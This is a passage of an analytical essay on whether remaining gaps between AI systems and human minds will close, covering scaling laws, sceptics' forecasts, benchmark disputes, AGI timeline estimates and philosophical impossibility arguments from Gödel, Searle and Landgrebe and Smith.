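Some of the remaining gaps may close as developers spend more on existing methods, while others may need methods that nobody has invented yet. It is hard to tell which are which, partly because the meaning of "scaling" has changed since the argument began.

### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation that goes into training it. For models of a sensible size for their budget, the formula was roughly

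L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C is the computation, C₀ is a constant and L is the average error. A model with error L typically gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of e^(−L), so an error of 3 means a probability of about 5%.

Ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the error falls from 3 to 2.67 and the typical probability rises from 5% to about 7%. Halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. Returns diminish steeply but predictably. Later versions of the formula add a constant, because some outcomes, such as a coin toss, can't be predicted with any amount of computation.

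The formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will have, because L is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one fragment in 100,000 depends on knowing how to multiply, and the probability a model gives those fragments rises from 1% to nearly 100%. The model has learned to multiply, but its average error has fallen by only about 0.00005, too little to notice on a chart. Developers can therefore forecast the next model's error quite accurately without knowing what it will be able to do.

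### What people now call scaling

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, a hundred attempts yield about five successes to reinforce, but if it never solves the problem, it has nothing to learn from. A model with better initial training can therefore learn from more problems.

Models also use more computation when they answer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of text it writes, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation and use each result in the next step. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, cites a mathematical result that models of this type can in principle do general reasoning if they can write down their steps. The result doesn't show that training will teach them to do so. Repeated attempts also help if a program can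 check the answers. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers of progress: initial training on text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and better harnesses. Todd predicted in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

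The newer methods didn't produce a sudden jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress was faster, but not dramatically.

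Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes much of the best AI forecasters' success to extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, though these forecasters have done worse on politics and culture. The best-known forecast of this kind is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the rest as open or too early to judge.

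But a straight trend line from 2019 to 2026 is weak evidence that scaling alone is enough, because developers also changed their methods during those years. If they had only made GPT-3 larger, progress might have slowed years ago. Language models have since solved Chollet's puzzles, which disproves the claim that none ever would, but people who said in 2023 that larger models alone wouldn't solve them may still have been right.

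### The Game Over thesis

In 2024 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson formulated what he called the Game Over thesis, the strongest general claim for current methods. The thesis is that AI of the current kind will match or beat the best humans within years at any task that has a reasonably objective measure of success and enough examples to train on.

Mathematics is the best case for the thesis, since a computer can check a formal proof and a huge number of proofs already exist. Even so, the speed seems to have astonished Aaronson. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him repeating "HOLY SHIT" four times to sum up the recent run of AI proofs.

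The thesis leaves out work without an objective measure, including choosing what to work on. It also leaves out tasks with few examples, such as negotiating the end of a war, which a government may do once in a generation and under different circumstances each time.

The phrase "enough examples" could also make the thesis impossible to refute. A clean kitchen is easy to recognise, but a robot has to practise in real kitchens or good simulations, which is slow and expensive. If robots still couldn't clean kitchens in 2034, a defender could say they hadn't had enough examples. The thesis is testable only if somebody says in advance how many examples are enough.

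People often need very few examples to learn a task. A system that needs a million examples where a person needs ten could satisfy the thesis and still be useless for most new tasks at work.

### Learning from less, and remembering it

Some critics think gaps like this are inherent to the method. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. This claim is too strong for reliability, since the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time has grown about as fast as the length they complete 50% of the time. It is more plausible for data efficiency and continual learning.

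Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. GPT-3 was trained in 2020 on roughly 2,000 times as many words as a child encounters by age thirteen. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion word fragments, or very roughly 27 trillion words, about 270,000 times the child's total.

Measured by the number of words they learn from, models have moved further from children as developers scaled them up. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because children also learn from what they see and touch, and models learn subjects that no child does, such as Finnish tax law and organic chemistry. The number of words is also a poor guide to how quickly a trained model learns something new. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person who succeeded at them. Models can therefore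 learn quite efficiently after training, even if the training itself was very inefficient.

AI models mostly don't retain what they learn after their main training ends. Lasting learning from experience after that point is called continual learning. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it, so it can learn about a customer's business only from text in its context window, the material it can take into account at one time. If an office worker reads, hears and says 20,000 words a day, those words would fill a window of a million tokens (word fragments), or about 750,000 words, in under eight working weeks. The model can summarise and keep notes, but these are a poor substitute for having learned a skill such as calming a particular client.

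Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks this weakness is fundamental because copying what learners say and do doesn't give a system the ability to learn as they do. A model trained on everything that novice and expert violin makers have written can sound like either one. But to become an expert on an instrument that nobody has written about, it would have to spend months learning and retain what it learned. In June 2025, Byrnes predicted that language models would not reach superintelligence and that a more brain-like method eventually would. Neither prediction has been tested yet.

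The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI's lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to replacing office workers. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he nonetheless expected superintelligence by 2030. Better notes and longer context windows may be enough for most jobs. This would be fairly easy to test by giving a model the same job for six months without retraining it and comparing its improvement with a new employee's.

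### What happened to the sceptics' predictions

*LLM Generality* reports that as recently as 2020, some people in the field argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". The post itself raised a more careful doubt about whether models could reason step by step in unfamiliar situations. As evidence that they couldn't, it cited failures at rearranging coloured blocks, planning trips and meetings, and solving Chollet's puzzles.

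The planning evidence was poor. A reader pointed out that one problem required a 14-day trip with 5 days in Bucharest, 4 in London and 7 in Reykjavik, a total of 16 days, which fits only if a travel day counts for both cities. The block problems seemed to be stronger evidence, because even the largest models solved almost none of them when researchers disguised them with strange vocabulary. Four months later, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the ordinary and the disguised versions, and *LLM Generality* added a correction saying that this should move readers significantly towards thinking that language models can reason generally.

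The post also gave only a 10% chance that language models on their own would reach 85% on the first set of puzzles before hybrid systems did. OpenAI's o3 arguably did that within six months.

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) made bolder predictions in March 2025. Ruthenis accepted the scaling laws but thought prediction error had little to do with general intelligence. He expected GPT-5 to be a smaller improvement than GPT-4.5 was, and GPT-6 to bring "subtle quality-of-life improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps". He also thought reinforcement learning would not meaningfully generalise beyond tasks that are easy to check.

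Ruthenis's forecast looked right for a few months. In *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming*, Marcus described widespread disappointment with GPT-5 in August 2025 and said people were posting ridiculous errors within hours. But GPT-6 Astra, a year later, was much more than a subtle improvement. Ruthenis could reply that his forecast was mainly about training larger models on more text, and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of Astra's improvement came from that. His claim about reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Models have improved at rating arguments and designing experiments, but nobody outside the companies knows which part of the training was responsible.

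Ruthenis also said that AI solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions, though he expected this not to happen. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, and AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI hasn't solved mathematics as a whole, but it is close enough that the rest of Ruthenis's forecast now deserves much less confidence.

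Most experts' forecasts were no better. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher thought AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came 28 years earlier. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

In 2025 Marcus also drew attention to a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed at long versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. *A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presents this as evidence that models can't reason reliably beyond what they trained on. But a puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. A system that understood the puzzle perfectly but made a mistake on one move in a thousand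 would still fail the ten-disc version 64% of the time, and people working with pencil and paper would make mistakes too.

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Sotala, 2025) used simpler tests, which makes the failures harder to excuse. Sotala gave several models a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a three-by-three board and asked for the shortest solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost track of the pieces, and one of them, Snake, disappeared and later came back. GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves. The minimum is 15, because the pieces have to travel 15 squares in total and a solution of that length exists. No legal solution has an even number of moves, so GPT-4.5 must have broken the rules somewhere.

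Claude did solve the puzzle when Sotala began by asking how to approach such problems in general. It described a suitable algorithm, then wrote a program that found the 15 moves. This suggests that it had the knowledge it needed but didn't apply it without that prompt.

Other models failed in similar ways. OpenAI's o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe to the same trick, and once resigned when it was one move from winning. In a story Claude wrote, two federal agents disguised themselves as health inspectors even though they had full legal powers. Sotala attributes these failures to models applying a familiar pattern without checking whether it makes sense in the situation.

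### Do developers just patch the holes?

Sotala thought AI companies might read the post and fix these failures. He wrote that if later models passed all the same tests, that would be "zero evidence" that they could reach AGI, because companies could easily train models on those tasks. Many people argue more broadly that developers close gaps one at a time with data made for each one, while the underlying weakness remains.

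It is reasonable to discount a model's success on a published test, as with any test that can be passed by a shortcut. The success is still some evidence of ability unless the model was certainly patched for that test, but it is better to try new tests of the same kind. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, did something close to this in 2023. She asked for a sequence of 20 words containing exactly two words repeated twice in a row and two repeated three times in a row. She said she wouldn't be surprised if models came to solve that exact prompt, but predicted that they would still fail at something similar that people find easy. *2025 in AI predictions* records that she later marked this prediction false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

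The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test of the skills that Sotala's sliding puzzle needed. The best models now play them about as well as people, although developers may have trained the models on similar games. Patching can't explain the new mathematical proofs, since nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to train on. Developers certainly gave the models a lot of practice at mathematics, but human mathematicians also get a lot of practice at university.

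How much the charge matters depends on how much each patch improves other skills. Suppose that paid work consists of 100,000 separate skills and that developers can train 2,000 a year. They will need 50 years if training one skill improves no others, but only five if it also brings nine related skills up to standard. Many smaller models scored well on ARC-AGI-2 but poorly on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that some training does little for skills it doesn't target. The strongest models seem to carry over much more of what they learn.

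This argument is older than reasoning models. Scott Alexander wrote in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that people should mostly expect the next update to fix particular failures of the image generator DALL-E. Gary Marcus had offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, which didn't yet exist, he and Ernest Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning. Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find such failures. Updates kept fixing known failures and critics kept finding new ones, so both men were right, and the exchange couldn't settle whether the method was sound. It would be more useful to record how long a determined critic takes to find a mistake that a ten-year-old would avoid, and whether that time is growing.

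### Are Astra's notes a different method?

Marcus has long wanted neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those in algebra or computer programs. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) treats the model's notes on ARC-AGI-3 as support for this approach. In one game, Astra used a shorthand beginning "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" to record the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms. It also wrote down which control did what.

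The notes support part of Marcus's argument, since Astra did some of its most impressive work with explicit symbols for objects and rules. But many people took him to mean that developers would have to build symbolic machinery into AI systems, because neural networks wouldn't acquire it through training. If Astra is a standard neural network, it learned to write and use these symbols without built-in machinery, as supporters of scaling would have hoped. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra's design to rule out the possibility that its developers built such machinery in.

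Marcus has a better case when models use tools. When Claude solved Sotala's puzzle, an ordinary program searched for the solution by following exact rules, so the combination of neural network and program was neurosymbolic in a literal sense. But the neural network wrote the program, and no engineer had to decide which symbols the program would need.

Researchers could test whether the notes guide Astra's play by secretly changing a recorded length from 1 to 2 and seeing whether the next moves change to match. If they did, Astra would be relying on the symbols; otherwise, the notes might be a by-product of some other process. Marcus says that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that not knowing how the system works makes him less sure what it can and can't do. Not knowing this should also make him less sure that the system vindicates him.

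### How long would a new method take?

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered "Probably so." Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also thinks language models are the wrong path, but he thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. People often conclude from such views that AGI must be far away.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that this doesn't follow. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years so far will probably last about t more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that the wait ends within x years is

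x / (t + x).

This probability is one half when x = t and one quarter when x = t/3. The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large discovery within three years. The table also covers longer waits and a larger kind of discovery.

| A discovery as large as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
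|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

Alexander uses the 25% column for the first two rows, and he is right that a one-in-four chance of AGI by about 2030 is too large to dismiss. But the same rule gives a one-in-four chance that the next discovery as important as the transformer takes more than 27 years. The estimate also depends heavily on which row is used. Alexander leaves out the last row because the brain is itself a neural network, so AGI will very likely use one too. That seems a good reason, though it doesn't show how closely the brain's learning resembles deep learning.

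AGI might also need more than one discovery. If it needed two, and each independently had a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both would be about 6%. If it needed six, one for each problem on the critics' list, the chance of getting them all would be about 0.02%. But the problems probably aren't independent. A system that learned continually from few examples would presumably become more reliable too, and evolution seems to have solved all six with one kind of brain.

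Alexander expects little delay between a discovery and its use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. He thinks companies will keep scaling language models for as long as it works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying the alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and then progress to resume from where it left off.

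Something like this has arguably happened once. GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, disappointed many people, and Ruthenis took it as a sign of steeply diminishing returns. By then OpenAI had found another source of progress in reasoning models, and the trend continued. Alexander counts reasoning as one of the landmark discoveries, but it was a much smaller change than replacing the transformer would be, because developers could add it to the models they had. A method that needed different chips, or that looked worse than language models until someone spent a billion dollars on it, could take far longer than a few months.

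Alexander is arguing against people who think a missing method makes AGI too remote to worry about, but several of the sceptics don't think that. Ruthenis, for example, guessed in 2025 that AGI was 5 to 15 years away. He thought few insights were missing, and that someone might find the right approach "possibly tomorrow", which by default would kill everyone within a year.

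## Is any gap fixed in principle?

Most critics of current AI methods accept that some future machine could do whatever people can do, but a few philosophers and scientists deny it. A proof that no machine could would be a much better reason to expect a permanent gap than machines' failures so far. Physicists who rule out perpetual motion machines aren't making a gaps argument, because they rely on a law of nature rather than on inventors' past failures.

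### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

A formal system consists of starting assumptions and exact rules for deriving other statements from them, so that a computer can check every step. It is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction in it. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about numbers.

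For a system F, Gödel constructed such a statement, G, which is about numbers but amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, F could also prove by calculation that this proof exists. That would contradict G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore can't prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. His argument has four steps:

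1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so some formal system F describes everything it can prove.
2. If F is consistent, the machine can't prove G.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that this machine can't, and the same goes for any other machine.

An engineer could add G to the machine's assumptions, but that would make a new machine with its own unprovable statement. Lucas compared this to a game in which his opponent names a machine first, and he then finds a statement it can't prove.

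Even if Lucas was right, people would have a permanent lead only at a task that hardly anyone needs done. He accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he called the question they cannot answer "niggling, even trivial". He needed only one difference because he wanted to show that minds and machines are not the same, not that minds are better.

### Can people know that their own reasoning is consistent?

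Most critics dispute the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel showed that G is true if F is consistent, and F can usually prove this conditional statement itself. To do better than the machine, the person also has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of assumptions about whole numbers, is consistent, but a machine that starts from stronger assumptions can prove this too.

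The hard case for Lucas's argument is a system that captures everything a mathematician can prove. Gödel proved, in his second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If the mathematician is such a system, she can't prove that she is consistent, so she can't use the argument to show that she isn't a machine.

Lucas replied that people may argue informally for their own consistency, and have to assume it to think at all. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that needing to assume something doesn't make it true. Mathematicians have been confident and wrong before. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to contain contradictions. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody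 found the mistake in it for 11 years.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answered that in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent machine would be prepared to assert anything. Language models now make this answer look weak. They sometimes contradict themselves, but they don't go on to assert everything, and they often correct a contradiction when somebody points it out. Turing had anticipated the point in his 1948 report, where he wrote that the argument from Gödel depends on the machine never making errors, which "is not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009).

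The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave a new version in 1994. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning is some formal system F, and she knows that whatever she proves is true. Then F plus the assumption "I am F" should also prove only truths, so she can see that the unprovable statement for this enlarged system is true. But she reached that conclusion by reasoning within the enlarged system, which can't prove the statement. Penrose concluded from this contradiction that she isn't F. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that claiming to know that all one's own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction even without the assumption "I am F", so Penrose's contradiction is no reason to deny that she is a machine.

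Even if a person is a consistent machine, they might never find out which one. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that nobody can construct G without a detailed understanding of F, and the system behind human reasoning may be too complicated for anyone to understand. People also seem to have blind spots. C. H. Whiteley's example was "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody thinks this shows that Lucas had a different kind of mind from his readers.

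Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that nobody can solve. Lucas thought Gödel privately believed the first, but the theorem doesn't establish which is true. Two recent papers that apply Gödel's results to AI don't show that humans are exempt from the limits they find for AI. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) does not aim to separate AI from human reasoning, and *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) extends its limit to human mathematicians if a finite formal system can describe how they reason.

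Artemov (2026) offers a different reply in *Provability of Consistency*. He argues that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert originally intended. A fixed procedure takes any derivation and produces a proof that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction, and Peano arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works. Peano arithmetic still can't prove the single general statement that Gödel used, which Artemov considers stronger than consistency requires.

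Artemov thinks this undercuts Lucas and Penrose, because machines could then establish their own consistency. It probably weakens their argument less than he suggests, since Lucas needed only one truth that the machine can't prove, and Gödel's statement is still one. Artemov also concedes that a trick procedure could meet the same formal condition, so his result should reassure only people who accept the informal proof behind it.

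### Are minds too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue for a far larger gap. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend it against the progress since then. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

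1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. No mathematics can model such a system well enough to predict what it will do.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human system.
5. So no machine will ever have it.

A complex system, in their sense, is something like the weather or an economy. Its parts and their roles change, energy keeps flowing through it, and small differences can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, meaning averages over many cases can be a bad guide to what happens in one case over time.

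They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average gain is 5% per round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies the money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. If many people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds, they should average about $13,000, but a typical player will have about 50 cents left. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar problem. A model can fit its training data extremely well and still fail if the future doesn't resemble that data, and they think human life never resembles the data closely enough.

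The gamble also shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model, since one line of arithmetic predicts what happens to the typical player. Landgrebe and Smith agree that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But then the argument has to depend on the other features of those systems, and it is much harder to prove anything about those features.

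Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that "cannot" could mean that nobody currently knows any mathematics that would do the job, or that no such mathematics could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need to show the second, but Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, thinks their evidence supports only the first. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They say that the necessary mathematics would be a bigger advance than calculus and that leading physicists have ruled it out, but people before Newton could have said much the same about calculus.

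### Does matching a mind require modelling it?

The claim that engineers must emulate the human system seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain, and evolution produced brains without modelling anything. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." A machine with general intelligence would only have to get results within the human range.

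Landgrebe and Smith also have an argument that doesn't depend on copying the brain. They say the world is full of complex systems, and an intelligent machine would have to cope with them. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) replies in a review of their book that the best tools anyone has for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models, which machines can use too. If those models aren't good enough for machines to cope, then people don't cope either.

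Driving is a good test of this disagreement. Rapaport reports that Landgrebe and Smith wrote that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, which nobody can get in a complex environment. Nobody has proved mathematically that Waymo's cars are safe, but the company estimates that they have far fewer serious crashes than average human drivers, and most people would call city traffic an open environment.

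Simon also distinguishes between copying a particular system and making another of the same type. It may be impossible to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will land, but a computer model can still simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, uploading a particular person's mind may require an exact copy, but building an intelligent machine doesn't.

### What their attack on benchmarks shows

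Landgrebe and Smith argue that high test scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects on which leading systems scored close to 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected programs that worked. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

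These faults are real, but memorised solutions inflate models' scores, while tests that reject working programs lower them. Landgrebe and Smith also point out that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to prevent memorisation. They add that its problems are longer and harder, which explains part of the difference.

They admit that bad benchmarks don't prove that general intelligence is impossible. But they predict that tests that keep introducing new material will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training data. When they published this in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's harness, had already mastered ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. The Riemann hypothesis was proved six weeks later, and no training data could have contained that proof.

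Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss computer-checked proofs. They could reply that mathematics has exact rules, so their theory allows machines to be good at it. This reply would protect their claim about open environments, but their prediction about new material would still be too broad.

### The argument from physics

Many people think that AI must be able to match the brain because the brain is a physical object. The argument is short:

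1. The brain is a finite physical system that obeys the laws of physics.
2. A universal computer can simulate any such system as accurately as anyone likes.
3. So a computer could reproduce whatever a brain does, including everything its owner says or writes.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed the claim about simulation in 1985. It goes well beyond the older Church–Turing thesis, which is that a computer can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Deutsch's claim is about everything in nature, and the machine he had in mind was a quantum computer.

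If both premises are true, the laws of physics don't fix any gap in performance. Lucas and Penrose would then be wrong about minds, unless minds are not physical. Penrose saw this and rejected the claim about simulation. He proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in tiny tubes inside brain cells, and that no computer can reproduce those processes. Critics replied that the brain is probably too warm for such effects to matter, and that there is little reason to believe in them without the argument from Gödel.

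There is another reason not to treat Deutsch's principle as certain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that some differential equations have solutions that no digital computer can compute. Nobody has shown that brains use anything like this, and it would be surprising if they did, because the noise in brain cells would probably drown out such fine differences.

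The argument doesn't establish how much computing power would be needed. Writing down the quantum state of just 300 particles, each with two possible states, can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Landgrebe and Smith put the number of particles in a brain at about 10²⁶. A quantum computer wouldn't have to write the numbers out, but it would still need an enormous number of parts. At the other extreme, if only the brain's overall processing matters, Moravec's estimate of its computing power is close to what one graphics card can do. The computing power needed therefore depends almost entirely on how much detail is necessary, which the laws of physics don't determine.

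Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to the argument from physics. They are right that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They also say that a simulation needs the brain's equations and exact starting state, which nobody can obtain, and that even a perfect simulation of one brain wouldn't predict the world around it.

The point about prediction seems irrelevant, because real brains don't reliably predict the world either, and a simulated brain would only have to respond to it as well as a person does. The point about equations is a good reason not to expect anyone to simulate a whole brain soon. But they set out to defend a mathematical impossibility, and this point supports only a weaker claim about what people can find out. They say they don't hold that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations are known, and they describe the obstacle as "in-practice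 unobtainability".

### Searle's Chinese room

Some philosophers think that a perfect simulation of a mind wouldn't understand anything, just as a perfect simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. The best-known argument for this is John Searle's, from 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man uses the rulebook to match the shapes of the characters and passes back answers that a native speaker would find perfect, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. A computer also handles symbols by following rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

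Searle argued against "strong AI", the view, as quoted in *Integral Biomathics*, that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". He considered the brain a machine, and thought another machine could understand things if it had the same causal powers.

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system. No single brain cell understands Chinese either, but a Chinese speaker does, so perhaps the man, the rules and the notes understand it together. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, still without understanding Chinese. But he would then have an enormously complicated second system running in his head, and his ignorance of Chinese might not tell us much about whether that system understands it.

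Campero and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the argument applies only to programs that follow explicit rules about symbols, like those of 1980, or to any computation. A neural network has little in it that resembles a clerk following a rulebook, although a clerk with enough time could work through its arithmetic by hand.

Whichever reading is right, Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so the gap he describes is in inner nature rather than performance. It is a difference in what lies behind the answers, such as whether anyone understands them or feels anything while giving them. A test can show that a gap in performance, meaning a difference in what people and machines can do, has closed, but a model that scores 100% on every test has done nothing that Searle said it couldn't.

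This helps to explain why people can agree about every test score and still reach opposite conclusions. In February 2026 a post on Leiter Reports, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), drew attention to an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues answered yes. The same month, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) complained about definitions of intelligence that don't separate it from "mere mimicry", a description he says critics commonly apply even to chess programs.

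### Retreat or original point?

Some people were already talking about understanding and consciousness before machines began to succeed, though AI enthusiasts often suspect that such talk started only then.

| Who | Date | What machines are said to lack | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz | 1714 | Perception | Inner nature |
| Jefferson | 1949 | Felt thoughts and emotions | Inner nature |
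| Lucas | 1961 | A proof of one true statement | Performance |
| Searle | 1980 | Understanding | Inner nature |
| Penrose | 1989 | Mathematical insight and consciousness | Both |
| Landgrebe and Smith | 2022 | General intelligence, will and consciousness | Both |

Leibniz, Jefferson and Searle were not retreating from failed forecasts when they made their arguments. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine as large as a mill and said that anyone who walked inside would find only parts pushing one another. Jefferson spoke when computers could barely store a page of text. Searle accepted, for the sake of argument, that a program could converse perfectly, decades before any came close.

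According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith's book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and gives failing to understand a pun as an example of how machines would fall short. Chatbots now explain puns quite well. Landgrebe and Smith's 2024 reply to critics, *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, says that language models "do not know anything". This objection wasn't new, since their *Why machines do not understand* (2023) says that the book already denied machines a will or consciousness. They were entitled to keep making that claim, but it can't be used to defend their claim about language.

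A gap in consciousness could be permanent for some machines and not for others. According to integrated information theory, a leading theory of consciousness, whether a system is conscious depends on how its physical parts affect one another. Some of its supporters think ordinary digital computers can't be conscious whatever program they run, though a machine with different hardware might be. Researchers could test the theory by studying brains, but not by measuring what chatbots can do.

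Claims about a machine's inner nature become partly testable when someone says that a particular task requires understanding. If a machine then does the task, either the machine understands or the task didn't require understanding. Machines can now translate novels, for example, so anyone who thought this required understanding has to accept one of those two conclusions.

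## Do past closures show that the remaining gaps will close?

Nobody has proved that any gap in performance is permanent, but that doesn't show that the gaps will close. Many people think the history of failed claims about what machines can't do shows that they will. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, recalls that prominent computer scientists said no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. He writes that, "if history is any teacher", any claim that "no machine will ever do X" is perhaps naive at worst and unimaginative at best.

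Written out, the argument is:

1. People have said that many abilities are beyond machines.
2. Machines have since matched most of them.
3. The abilities that machines still lack are similar to the ones they have matched.
4. So machines will match the remaining abilities too.

People usually leave out the claim that the remaining gaps are similar to the ones that have closed, but the argument from past closures depends on it. If the easier gaps closed first, their closing is no reason to expect the rest to close, just as someone who picks out the soft chocolates in a box and eats them first has no reason to expect the rest to be soft.

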